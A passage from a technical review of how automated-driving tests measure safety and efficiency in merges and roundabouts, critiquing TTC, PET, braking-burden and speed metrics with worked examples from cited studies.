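Another possible summary is TTC when a driver first takes evasive action. Westhofen and colleagues say that no way of summarising an indicator over time is yet known to be best in general, and they call for experiments comparing the options. They also point out that the tester has to combine values across vehicles. For a merging ego vehicle, these include at least the cars ahead of and behind the gap.

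TTC is also hard to average over runs because it is often infinite. If one run has a minimum TTC of 2.5 seconds and the cars in another never close on each other, the average is infinite. It becomes 2.5 seconds if the tester drops the infinite value, or 6.25 seconds if the tester caps values at 10 seconds. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* uses the inverse, 1/TTC, and sets it to zero when the vehicles are not on a collision course. The two runs then score 0.4 and 0 per second and average 0.2 per second, without a cap. Reporting the share of merges with a TTC below some threshold also avoids the problem and is easier to explain.

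### What RACE-SM measured

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) reports that share for a program trained to merge considerately. During training, the program earned rewards for its own progress and for the convenience of the cars directly ahead of and behind the gap it merged into. Poots varied the balance between these two rewards and tested each setting on 100 merges into traffic moving at about 26 m/s.

Poots calculates TTC at the moment of merging, separately for the first car ahead and the first car behind, and reports how often each is under 10 seconds. Poots also counts conflicts, in which at least one party brakes hard.

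| What the reward counted | Collisions | Conflicts | TTC to car ahead under 10 s | TTC to car behind under 10 s | Average merging speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle only | 1% | 9% | 0% | 5% | 21.4 m/s |
| Both equally | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 24.1 m/s |
| Other cars only | 0% | 7% | 9% | 0% | 24.7 m/s |

(The paper's discussion attributes the 3 percent to the car behind, but its results table gives it for the car ahead.)

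The selfish program would rank first if TTC were measured only to the car ahead, with no merges under the threshold, but last if TTC were measured only to the car behind. It tended to enter slowly in front of faster cars, which gives the ego vehicle a comfortable merge but leaves the car behind to resolve the conflict. The program that considered only other cars' interests often entered too fast for the car ahead, and four of its seven conflicts involved hard braking by the ego vehicle.

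Collision counts alone would have shown little of this, since one crash in 100 merges is no real evidence of a higher crash rate than none in 100. Even the difference between 9 conflicts and 2 could still be chance, though only barely. The gap between 9 percent and 0 percent in TTC to the car ahead is stronger evidence.

Ten seconds is a very loose TTC threshold. At the selfish program's average merging speed, a car approaching from behind at 26 m/s would be under it from 46 metres away and would need to brake at only 0.23 m/s². Even so, the selfish program had 9 conflicts, but at most 5 of its merges were under 10 seconds in either direction. Unless one merge produced several conflicts, at least four conflicts happened in merges that the threshold did not flag. Tight gaps at matching speeds could explain them, or a driver changing speed after the moment of merging. A headway column would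 have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the thresholds come from

Most studies use thresholds much lower than 10 seconds. Westhofen's catalogue lists 1 second, from Hayward's original work, as well as 1.22, 1.5 and 3 seconds. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common choice.

The 1.5-second threshold is used because observers of real intersections found that it separated normal encounters from critical ones fairly well, and because it is a traditional estimate of a driver's reaction time. A driver who notices the danger at a TTC of 1.5 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to react hits the other car without having braked. At a TTC of 3 seconds and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same driver would still have 15 metres left after reacting and could avoid the collision by braking at 3.3 m/s². A 3-second threshold therefore also flags situations that an ordinary driver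 can still resolve with firm braking.

Neither number suits every situation. A TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous on a fast motorway but routine between two drivers cooperating in a lane change. The reaction-time argument is also based on human drivers, so it applies better to the human driver behind the ego vehicle than to the automated ego vehicle itself, which might react to the car ahead in a fraction of a second.

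At the other extreme, *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated driving scenarios, uses the minimum TTC to the car ahead and labels a run unsafe below 0.5 seconds and a near miss below 1 second. It describes these values as consistent with established standards, although 1 second is the lowest in Westhofen's catalogue. At a TTC of 0.5 seconds, the required deceleration in m/s² equals the closing speed in m/s, so a rear car closing at 10 m/s has to brake at 10 m/s². As *AuthSim* (2025) notes, braking alone can't prevent the crash once the required deceleration exceeds what the rear car's brakes can deliver. At high closing speeds, *AgentDrive*'s "unsafe" label therefore comes too late to identify a near miss that a driver could have escaped by braking.

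Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose program A has a minimum TTC of 1.2 seconds in 4 of 100 merges, program B has a minimum of 2.5 seconds in 20 of 100, and both stay above 4 seconds in the rest. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, A has 4 near misses and B has none, but with a threshold of 3 seconds, A still has 4 and B has 20. B bothers other drivers more often, but A leaves them less time than they need to react, which seems worse if the aim is to avoid crashes. If a paper reports only one threshold, readers cannot see that the ranking depends on it. Reporting the share of merges below 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds would show this and add one line to a table.

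### Braking by the car behind

A merge can avoid a collision because the ego vehicle chose a good gap or because the driver behind braked hard. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) counts a merge as successful if the ego vehicle gets through without stopping or colliding, "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles". Several versions of the paper's program had no collisions in roughly 19,000 test merges each.

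In Lin and colleagues' simulation, cars on the main road normally brake at up to 4.5 m/s² but can reach 9 m/s² in an emergency. If a car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres before their speeds match. The simulation registers a collision when the gap falls below 2.5 metres. The ego vehicle could therefore enter at 20 m/s about 8 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s, and the merge would still count as a success if the simulated driver braked instantly. A human driver who took a second to react would need about 18 metres.

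Lin and colleagues penalised braking by the car behind during training, so their program may well have merged without making that car brake hard. But their test results don't include how hard it braked, only collisions, speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and whether the ego vehicle merged ahead of or behind the nearest following car. In more than 80 percent of merges the ego vehicle went ahead, which can force the following car to brake.

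*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk cost to the collision count. In light traffic, three of its programs each crashed in 2 of 400 runs (0.5 percent), but their average costs were 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10. The cost combines predicted collisions with other difficulties, such as running out of ramp, so it shows that some programs took more risks than others, but not how much braking they forced on the car behind.

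A tester can directly measure the burden a merge places on the following car. Required deceleration at the moment of entry measures how hard that car needs to brake because of the ego vehicle's choice, while its peak deceleration and speed loss measure how it actually responded. The required and actual braking can differ a lot, because a simulated driver may brake early, late or more than necessary. If the following car slows down before the ego vehicle enters, TTC at the moment of merging may look comfortable because that car has already braked.

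The recording also has to continue long enough after the merge to capture later collisions and delays. Lin and colleagues follow the ego vehicle for 100 metres past the merging point, or four seconds at 25 m/s, because a wrong gap or speed can still cause a collision there. In the tight entry, the required deceleration is zero, but the driver behind will want more than 5 metres of space at 30 m/s. Dropping back to a 30-metre gap by driving 2 m/s slower than the ego vehicle takes 12.5 seconds, so a four-second recording would miss most of the delay.

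## Post-encroachment time and gap choice at a roundabout

Time to collision, headway and required deceleration work best when one car is behind another in the same lane. At a roundabout entry, the ego vehicle comes in from the side, and neither it nor the circulating car follows the other until both are on the circle. Whether they collide depends on when each reaches the *conflict zone*, the patch of road their paths share. If the circulating car has left the zone before the ego vehicle arrives, the two miss each other.

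*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the number of seconds between one vehicle leaving the conflict zone and another entering it, so it measures how narrowly they miss each other. This definition goes back to *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Allen, Shin and Cooper, 1978). The *SSM Device*, which records near misses in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO, provides PET for crossing and merging paths but not for car-following, according to its documentation.

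A roundabout entry is partly a crossing and partly a merge, so it is hard to classify. SSAM, a program from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), finds near misses in simulated traffic. When two cars come from different roads, it classifies the conflict by the angle at which they converge. An angle below 30 degrees is a rear-end conflict, one above 85 degrees is a crossing conflict, and anything in between is a lane-change conflict. According to the manual, the choice can be subjective when one car is circulating and the other is entering. Two roundabouts with slightly different entry angles could therefore get different counts of crossing conflicts from the same driving.

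### One entry, second by second

Suppose the conflict zone is 3 metres long on each path, all cars are 5 metres long, and two circulating cars approach at 8 m/s. Each occupies the zone for one second, because it travels 8 metres between its front entering and its rear leaving. The ego vehicle waits at the yield line, 4 metres short of the zone. When the first car has left the zone, the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² until it reaches 8 m/s.

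| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | First car's front enters the zone |
| 1.0 s | First car's rear leaves; ego vehicle sets off |
| 3.0 s | Ego vehicle's front enters |
| 4.5 s | Ego vehicle's rear leaves |
| 6.0 s | Second car's front enters |

PET is 2.0 seconds between the first car and the ego vehicle, and 1.5 seconds between the ego vehicle and the second car.

The *accepted gap* is the space in the circulating traffic that the entering driver decides to use. Here it is 5 seconds from the first car's rear to the second car's front, made up of 2.0 seconds before the ego vehicle enters the zone, 1.5 while it is inside and 1.5 after it leaves. The gap is 6 seconds when measured from front to front.

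PET measures an outcome that depends on both the ego vehicle's choice of gap and the other driver's response. If the ego vehicle took a 4-second gap in the same way, it would leave the zone only half a second before the second car arrived. If the second driver braked in response and arrived a second later, PET would be 1.5 seconds, the same as with the longer gap. To grade the choice itself, a tester needs the accepted gap, measured when the ego vehicle set off.

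Drivers may also choose gaps differently when the car they pull in front of is automated. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compares lane changes in front of automated and human-driven cars in recordings released by Waymo. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of automated cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven ones, but gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of automated cars, at 9.1 percent against 14.4 percent. These figures are for lane changes and may not apply to roundabouts.

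PET also depends on the size of the conflict zone. For merging paths, SUMO reduces the zone to a line across the start of the shared lane. If that line lay at the near edge of the 3-metre zone, the two PETs in the example would be 2.4 and 2.0 seconds instead of 2.0 and 1.5, even though the driving is identical. PETs from different simulators are therefore comparable only if the zones match.

### What PET leaves out

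PET does not account for speed. It does not distinguish a one-second gap between cars travelling at 4 m/s from the same gap at 14 m/s, although a collision at the higher speed would be far worse.

At a roundabout, post-encroachment time (PET) also doesn't account for what happens after the second car reaches the conflict zone. Crossing cars separate after the zone, but merging cars continue in the same lane, so FHWA assigns crossing streams a conflict point and merging streams a conflict line. In the example, the ego vehicle is 15 metres ahead when the second car reaches the zone, and both are travelling at 8 m/s. Suppose instead that the ego vehicle leaves the zone at 3 m/s and holds that speed, and the second car again arrives 1.5 seconds later at 8 m/s. PET is still 1.5 seconds, but the ego vehicle is only 7.5 metres ahead, time to collision is 1.5 seconds, and the driver behind has to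 brake.

Testers can only calculate PET after both cars have passed through. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (Li, Temmen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that is available earlier, the difference between the two cars' estimated arrival times at the point where the entry lane meets the circle. Each arrival time is the car's distance to that point, minus 2 metres for the size of the vehicle, divided by its current speed. An ego vehicle 14 metres away at 6 m/s would arrive in 2 seconds and a circulating car 26 metres away at 8 m/s would arrive in 3, a difference of 1 second.

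Li, Temmen and colleagues built this measure to generate test scenarios, and using it to grade driving would need care. If the ego vehicle in this example slows down to give way, its predicted arrival moves from a second before the other car's to well after it. The difference between the two passes through zero during that change, so a tester who recorded the minimum would mistake a proper yield for a near-collision.

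Some runs have no PET. In a collision, neither car leaves the zone before the other enters. If one of the cars never reaches the zone, there is no second time to subtract. The tester has to assign a value or a label to these runs, which made up more than three quarters of the total in one of the two roundabout tests described next.

### The Behavioral Competency Test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the October 2026 study with the roundabout-entry test mentioned earlier, uses PET to grade the driving software Autoware.Universe. Henry Liu, Tinghan Wang and colleagues modelled the study's Behavioral Competency Test on a driving-licence exam. It covers 14 skills, and the software fails a skill if it has a single collision. Autoware.Universe passed six skills and failed both roundabout skills. The testers gave it the true positions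 of other vehicles instead of sensor data, so perception errors can't explain the failures.

In the *joining* task, the ego vehicle enters a roundabout where another car is circulating. In the *responding* task, the ego vehicle is on the circle and another car enters. The ego vehicle's starting distance from the conflict point and the other car's starting speed define each case.

To grade a case's difficulty, the testers work out the least braking or acceleration that would avoid a collision, then compare it with what human drivers did in rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. For braking in the joining task, the bands are:

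| Risk level | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.33 m/s² |
| Low | 0.33 to 2.48 m/s² |
| Medium | 2.48 to 5.59 m/s² |
| High | 5.59 to 7.06 m/s² |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 m/s² |

Roughly 10 percent of the human braking was harder than the lower limit of the medium band, and 1 percent was harder than the lower limit of the high band. The top limit is the hardest braking the testers assume is possible on a dry road.

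The study leaves out trivial cases, which are uninformative, and infeasible ones, which no driver could pass, and samples the riskier regions more densely. *Part I*, which sets out the method, assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that the range of similar cases shrinks as the risk grows. The sampling produced 40 cases for joining and 74 for responding. Because the sample favours hard cases, its collision rates are not estimates of crash rates on the road. The same project estimates those in a separate test.

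The testers run each case three times because the software doesn't always do the same thing. In the joining task, one case ended in a collision all three times, two cases did so twice, and one did so once. With one run per case, the testers would on average have found fewer than three of these four failing cases.

Runs without a collision get one of five labels, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The main thresholds for the roundabout tasks are:

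| Label | PET | Closest distance to the zone | Minimum TTC, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | under 1.0 s | under 0.5 m | 1.5 or more |
| Assertive | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 0.5 to 3 m | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Normal | 1.5 to 2.0 s | 3 to 8 m | 0 to 1.0 |
| Conservative | 2.0 to 5.0 s | 8 to 15 m | −0.5 to 0 |
| Ultra-conservative | 5.0 s or more | over 15 m | under −0.5 |

The distance is the closest the ego vehicle comes to the zone while the other car is in it. The last column adjusts TTC for the difficulty of the case. A value of 0 means the minimum TTC equals that of a driver who brakes at once, and 1 means it equals that of a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds. The scale is logarithmic, so if these two reference values were 2 seconds and 1 second, a minimum of 1.4 seconds would score about 0.5 and one of 0.7 seconds about 1.5. When the measures disagree, the case gets the most aggressive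 label.

Overly wide margins count as a fault, as do overly narrow ones. *Part I* argues that excessive caution slows traffic, and that braking earlier or harder than other drivers expect can cause rear-end collisions. The boundaries are partly subjective, though. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats a PET above 2 seconds as normal interaction, yet they classify 2 to 5 seconds as conservative on their own scale.

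In this study, PET is positive if the other car went first and negative if the ego vehicle did. Any value below 1 second counts as aggressive, so every negative value does too, however large the margin. In the worked example, the ego vehicle left the zone 1.5 seconds before the second car arrived. Its PET would be −1.5 seconds, which counts as aggressive, whereas the same margin with the other car first would count as normal.

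### Joining: too cautious and still unsafe

The software collided in 8 of its 120 joining runs. In the other 112 it was very cautious about entering. PET could be measured in only 27 of those runs, and in all 27 the ego vehicle let the circulating car go first and entered the zone 4.5 to 6.1 seconds after that car had left. A car that always left such a margin would have to refuse the 5-second gap in the worked example, because it would still be in the zone when the second car arrived.

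In the remaining 85 runs, the circulating car never reached the conflict zone, possibly because it was too far away when the test stopped. A run ends once a collision is no longer possible. Liu and colleagues treat these runs inconsistently. Their appendix counts all 85 as ultra-conservative, for a total of 99 runs under that label. Their main results table has only 16 ultra-conservative runs and lists 83 as normal. The ultra-conservative counts also differ by 83, so nearly all the runs without a PET must be labelled ultra-conservative in the appendix and normal in the table. A reader of the table alone would conclude that the software usually enters like an ordinary driver, but the measured PETs don't support that.

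The same software could be so cautious and still crash because it braked nearly as hard in easy situations as in urgent ones. In the collision-free runs, it braked at a median of about 2.5 m/s², although none of them needed more than 1.85 m/s². In 76 percent of those runs, it braked harder than necessary to stop with 4 metres to spare. In the eight collisions, it needed 3.4 to 4.1 m/s² but braked at 2.6 to 3.0 m/s².

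The car reacted quickly enough in the collisions, taking 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. At 5 m/s, a car that reacts after half a second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 7.5 metres to stop. In all eight collisions, the car started 6.1 to 7.2 metres from the conflict zone, and in every other run it started at least 9.7 metres away. Braking at 4 m/s², which is in the medium-risk band, would have stopped the car in 5.6 metres.

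An average PET would hide all this. The 27 measured values must average between 4.8 and 5.5 seconds. Counting the eight collisions as zero, as the study does, lowers the average to between 3.7 and 4.3 seconds, which is still in the conservative band. The average looks safe because a long wait in one run offsets a crash in another, but three extra seconds of margin for one driver don't protect the driver whom the ego vehicle hits. The lowest values, or the share of runs below 1 second, would show the problem.

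### Responding: a 46 percent collision rate

On the circle, the software collided in 102 of 222 runs (45.9 percent). It reacted within 1.5 seconds in 82 of those collisions but then barely slowed down. Its average braking was 0.5 m/s² or less in 96 of the 102, while the median braking required was 4.8 m/s².

In many of the collision-free runs, the ego vehicle seems to have behaved as it did in the collisions, but with luckier timing. In 47 of the 120, it cleared the conflict point up to 1.7 seconds before the entering car reached it. In another 57, both cars covered the point at overlapping times without touching, which the study records as a PET of zero. The 102 collisions are also recorded as zero, so 159 of the 222 runs have a PET of zero, and only the separate collision label shows which ones ended in a crash.

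The ego vehicle gave way in only 15 runs, leaving margins of 4.9 to 7.4 seconds. No run had a margin between 0 and 4.9 seconds, so the software either drove on or waited for a very long time. Averaging signed PETs would hide this pattern, because runs at −2 and +2 seconds average to zero, the value assigned to a collision.

Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting shares instead of an average PET. Their table lists the collision rate alongside the shares for the five labels, and the six figures add up to 100 percent. They grade behaviour separately for the approach, while both cars are heading for the zone, and for the time after one car has left it.

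| Share of runs | Joining, approach | Joining, after | Responding, approach | Responding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 6.7% | 6.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Aggressive | 0% | 0% | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Assertive | 7.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Normal | 7.5% | 69.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Conservative | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Ultra-conservative | 47.5% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |

(The 69.2 percent is the disputed figure for runs without a PET.)

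This layout includes every crashed run in the total, and a high share of conservative runs can't offset a crash. If the table covered only collision-free runs, the joining columns would show no sign of danger.

### Does right of way excuse a collision?

In the joining task, the ego vehicle had to give way, so its eight collisions were failures to yield. In the responding task, it had priority and the entering car should have waited, so a score based on legal fault would not count most of the 102 collisions against the ego vehicle.

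There is a good case for some leniency, because a circulating car that stops for everyone who might pull out holds up the roundabout and surprises the drivers behind. Two of the responding cases show the danger. In all six of their runs, the ego vehicle reached the conflict point first, then braked to about 0.5 m/s just beyond it, and the entering car hit it from behind. Both cases were low-risk, and driving on would probably have avoided the collision.

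The "aggressive" label is also unfair when the ego vehicle has priority. In the 47 runs where it cleared the conflict point first, it did what the rules entitle it to do. Some of those margins were uncomfortably small, but the run with 1.7 seconds to spare gets the same label. The study would describe the behaviour better if it graded the margin and recorded separately which vehicle went first and which had priority.

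The collisions are harder to excuse. Li, Temmen and colleagues describe failure to yield as a key factor in roundabout accidents, so a car on the circle has to be prepared for it. The task is meant to test the response to an entering car, and the testers had already removed the cases in which no driver could have avoided a crash. Braking at only 1 to 3 m/s², which most drivers would manage without difficulty, would have prevented about a quarter of the collisions. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their crash-rate test, where the software did not respond to aggressive drivers on lower-priority roads until they were in its path. They find it understandable that the software kept to its right of way, but still fault it for not driving more cautiously.

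Other collisions may have been unavoidable. In 14 runs the required braking exceeded 10 m/s², more than the testers' limit for a dry road, although an earlier reaction might have helped in some of them. In the cut-in example that *Part I* uses to explain the method, the other car holds its speed and doesn't react to the ego vehicle. If the entering cars at the roundabout did the same, human drivers in their place would have prevented some of the 102 collisions by braking at the last moment.

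A safety score for this task should therefore fall with every collision that the ego vehicle could have avoided by reasonable braking, whoever had priority. Fault should have its own column, because a developer needs to know whether the software breaks the rules or fails to cope when other drivers break them. The fault rule that Cornelisse and colleagues apply can't replace the avoidability test, because it would not blame the software for any of the six rear-end collisions that the software's needless braking caused.

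## Measuring efficiency without rewarding haste or hesitation

A car that drives very slowly or rejects every gap will have few collisions or near misses. Testers therefore also measure efficiency, which can mean how quickly the car completes the maneuver or how well the surrounding traffic flows.

### Six measures of efficiency

*Mean speed* is the distance covered divided by the time taken. *Scaled speed* converts mean speed to a score from 0 to 1 using two chosen bounds, such as 20 and 30 m/s. *Time to merge* runs from the start until the ego vehicle has joined its new lane. *Delay* is the extra time compared with an unobstructed drive over the same distance. The *share of the time limit left* is the fraction of the allowed time that the ego vehicle didn't use. *Throughput* is the number of vehicles of all kinds that get through per hour.

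Suppose a merge is complete after 340 metres and the time limit is 40 seconds. An unobstructed car travelling at 30 m/s covers that distance in 11.3 seconds. Four runs compare as follows on the five measures that apply to a single car.

| Run | Mean speed | Scaled speed | Time to merge | Delay so far | Time limit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through at 27 m/s | 27 m/s | 0.7 | 12.6 s | 1.3 s | 69% |
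| Drives through at 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 0 | 17 s | 5.7 s | 58% |
| Crashes after 5 s at 29 m/s | 29 m/s | 0.9 | none | 0.2 s | 88% |
| Stops after 200 m and times out | 5 m/s | 0 | none | 33.3 s | 0% |

The crashed run has the best value in every column where it has one, because it ended before the car could lose any time. The timed-out run gets the same scaled speed as the slow but successful one, because the scale does not go below 20 m/s.

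A crashed car directly lowers throughput by one arrival. Its larger effect depends on whether the simulator removes the wreck or leaves it blocking the lane.

Time to merge is undefined for a run without a merge, so the average covers only completed merges unless the tester assigns a time to failed runs. In a test of merging from an adjacent lane, *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* reports 11.8 seconds for its own planner, which completed 75 percent of its merges, and 13.0 seconds for another planner, which completed 37.5 percent. (These percentages fit 16 runs, not the stated 20.) If each failed merge counted as 20 seconds, the averages would be 13.9 and 17.4 seconds, and the difference would grow from 1.2 to 3.5 seconds.

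*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests groups of six to twelve vehicles, some of them automated cars that cooperate. It records the full time limit as the delay for any vehicle that fails to clear the area, so a car that crashes after three seconds gets the same delay as one that waits until time runs out.

If a failed run is counted as taking the full time limit, the length of that limit can change the ranking. Suppose program A always takes 20 seconds, while program B takes 12 seconds in 90 percent of runs and fails in the rest. B averages 16.8 seconds with a 60-second limit, which makes it look faster than A, but 22.8 seconds with a 120-second limit, which makes it look slower. Readers therefore need the success rate as well as the delay. In the merging test of Fang and colleagues, one method averaged 13.7 seconds of delay but failed in 13 percent of runs, while a first-come-first-served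 method averaged 15.9 seconds and had no failures.

The share of the time limit left is correctly zero for a timeout, but the tester has to set it to zero by hand for crashed runs. It also depends on the chosen limit. The 20 m/s run above has 58 percent of a 40-second limit left, but it would have only 15 percent of a 20-second limit left. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes LaMPilot-Bench, a benchmark built on HighwayEnv whose time-efficiency score uses a preset time limit.

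### Speed compared with the traffic

A fixed speed scale penalises a car in a queue even if nobody there could go faster. *Projected Attainable Speed Space* (2026) argues that an efficiency measure should depend on whether the car has room to speed up and whether it uses that room. *LimSim++* (2024) takes a simpler approach and compares the ego vehicle's speed with either the average speed of the vehicles around it or the speed limit.

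Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes in CARLA, also compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of surrounding traffic. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it calculates the ego vehicle's speed as a percentage of the traffic's at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and averages the results. The checkpoints are spaced by distance, not time, so a car that stands still for five minutes between two of them but otherwise keeps up with traffic would score at least 95 percent.

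The percentage can also exceed 100. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an efficiency of 255.84 for its driving program and presents this as a marked improvement over an earlier program's 151.48. Passing stationary or very slow cars could explain some of the higher figure, but driving at two and a half times the speed of nearby traffic is not obviously better than driving at one and a half times. Capping each reading at 100 percent would keep the score from rewarding haste.

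### A speed score that includes the crashes

Anvar and colleagues include crashed runs in their speed score. They average the ego vehicle's speed within each run, then across all 100 runs of a task, and place the result on the scale from 20 to 30 m/s. The trained program in their merge test is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. The table compares it with two language models.

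| Program | Success rate | Speed score | Mean speed | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 73% | 0.74 | 27.4 m/s | 1.07 |
| Gemma3-12B | 75% | 0.14 | 21.4 m/s | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 0.56 | 25.6 m/s | 0.01 |

The speed score separates Gemma3-12B from the DQN, but it exaggerates the practical difference because its lower bound is 20 m/s. Over the 340 metres of the merge task, driving at 21.4 m/s takes only 3.5 seconds longer than driving at 27.4 m/s.

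Qwen3-14B's score of 0.56 is harder to interpret. The ego vehicle starts at 30 m/s. If it brakes steadily to 20 m/s over four seconds and then holds that speed, it finishes in 16 seconds and scores 0.13. If it brakes the same way but crashes at the four-second mark, its average speed is 25 m/s and it scores 0.5. Qwen3-14B crashed in 69 of its 100 runs, so early crashes may have raised its speed score more than fast driving did. Separate averages for crashed and completed runs would show whether this happened.

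The score also depends on whether it is limited to the range 0 to 1 before or after averaging. Anvar and colleagues limit it after averaging, whereas the Farama code for HighwayEnv's speed reward does so at every step. A car that spends half its time at 15 m/s and half at 25 m/s scores 0 by the first method and 0.25 by the second.

### How slow driving thins the traffic

The two language models had instructions to hold about 30 m/s when it was safe, but to put safety first and slow down if unsure. Anvar and colleagues tested them in a few fixed situations. In one, the car was travelling at 25 m/s with a time to collision of 6 seconds in its own lane. The researchers judged that a human would most likely speed up, but neither model changed what the car was doing. A test like this makes it possible to identify excessive caution without waiting to see how a run ends.

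In a full run, HighwayEnv can reward such caution because the other cars pull away from a slow ego vehicle, as Anvar and colleagues found. Only one of the merge task's four background cars starts behind the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes to 20 m/s as above and the others hold their starting speeds, that car draws level after about four seconds. All the traffic is then ahead, most of it moving away at around 10 m/s, and no new cars arrive from behind. On a real motorway, more cars would arrive from behind, and their drivers would have to brake or change lanes.

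Slowing down probably gives more protection on an ordinary stretch of road than in a merge. On a simplified highway task, Gemma3-12B avoided a collision in 94 percent of runs with a speed score of 0.05, but it crashed in a quarter of its merges.

CARLA's first public leaderboard created a similar incentive. It had no penalty for low speed, and according to *SimLingo* (2025) most programs drove very slowly, which made it much easier to react to other road users. Bench2Drive discourages crawling more strongly, because it ends the run of a car that blocks the road. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that across eight programs, efficiency correlated strongly (r = 0.85) with the benchmark's main driving score, even though that score does not include efficiency. The paper attributes the correlation to programs that stall or crawl and so do not finish their routes.

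### Time that other drivers lose

A car can save time by delaying other drivers. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls onto a roundabout 4 seconds earlier than it should, and three circulating cars each lose 2 seconds by braking. Its own delay falls by 4 seconds, but the total delay of all four cars rises by 2 seconds. Forcing the car behind to brake during a merge is also a safety concern.

Hesitation can cause more delay than the ego vehicle's own record shows. If the ego vehicle waits 10 seconds longer than necessary with five cars queuing behind it, its record shows 10 seconds of delay and no near misses, but the six cars together lose 60 seconds. A test with only one other car, like the roundabout test of Autoware.Universe, can't measure the delay to following cars because there is no queue.

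Making room for merging cars can slow traffic. *Z-Merge* compares its method with one in which cars on the main road open gaps for cars on the ramp. Under the gap-making method, raising the share of automated cars from 5 to 60 percent barely changed average speed, and in some cases lowered it. Some cars had to brake to open the gaps, which caused congestion upstream, and cars on the ramp often failed to use the gaps because the method doesn't control lane changes. The paper's own method, which coordinates cars in the merging area and upstream of it, raised average speed by up to 118.6 percent compared with the gap-making method.

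### Measuring the whole road

In an early example of a whole-road measure, Das and Won (2021) evaluated *SAINT-ACC*, a cruise-control system that adjusts the distance between cars so that others can merge, by the average speed of all vehicles on a 1.5-kilometre stretch with a ramp. The average speed was up to 36.2 percent higher when 80 percent of cars used the system than when no cars did. But when fewer than 40 percent used it, the ride became less comfortable, possibly because cars without the system had to brake sharply behind those that opened gaps.

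Das and Won also tried the system on a roundabout, where circulating cars made room for entering ones. They report a higher average speed than with a baseline method but don't say by how much, so the result is weak evidence about roundabouts.

*Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (Ferrarotti, Luca and colleagues, 2024) simulates a roundabout in Milan with 1,540 vehicles an hour and reports the average crossing time separately for automated and human-driven cars.

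| Share of automated cars | Automated cars | Human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 17.94 s |
| 10% | 17.15 s | 17.32 s |
| 50% | 16.58 s | 16.99 s |
| 100% | 15.31 s | – |

The separate columns show that the automated cars did not gain time by slowing down human drivers, which an average over all cars could not have shown. The study's evidence on safety is much weaker. It comes from the impressions of ten people in a driving simulator, eight of whom felt safer when 80 percent of the cars were automated than when 20 percent were.

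Throughput is most informative when the road is busy, because on a quiet road it is limited by how many cars arrive. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control*, compared their method with several others at three traffic levels. In light traffic, their method took 21 seconds to merge and the competing method with the highest success rate took 24, but throughput was almost the same, at 292 and 290 vehicles an hour. In dense traffic, the times were 30 and 34 seconds, and throughput was 930 and 810 vehicles an hour. Some of this throughput gain may come from avoiding crashes, because the other method had a collision rate of 0.19 and theirs had no collisions.

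Average speed has a different weakness, which is that it usually covers only the cars already on the measured stretch. If a queue forms before that stretch, the cars in it don't lower the average. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Ego2Flow*, avoid this by including every trip that should have started during the test. At each moment, a trip loses time at this rate:

rate of delay = 1 − (forward speed / free-flow speed)

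Ten seconds at half the free-flow speed therefore add 5 seconds of delay. A car that has left its route, or is still waiting to enter the road, adds a full second of delay every second until the test ends, so failing early doesn't improve its result. The rate can't go below zero, so a car can't make up for a long wait by speeding afterwards.

Dong and colleagues tested five driving programs on simulated city streets, with each program controlling either all vehicles or about 30 percent of them. On average, a simple rule-based controller completed 89 percent of trips, while LEAD, a learned program that does well in single-car tests, completed 56 percent. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the rule-based controller gets its information directly from the simulator and LEAD relies on sensor data. It still shows that a program that does well with one car won't necessarily keep traffic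 flowing when it controls many.

### Plotting safety against efficiency

A scatter plot can show safety on one axis and efficiency on the other, with each driving program as a point, instead of merging the two into one number. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The programs that no other program dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Choosing among them requires deciding how to trade safety against time, and in a composite score the weights set that trade-off.

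Anvar and colleagues draw such a plot with success rate and speed score. It also includes DQN programs for which a language model rated each action during training. Here are six of the 16 programs they tested on the merge task:

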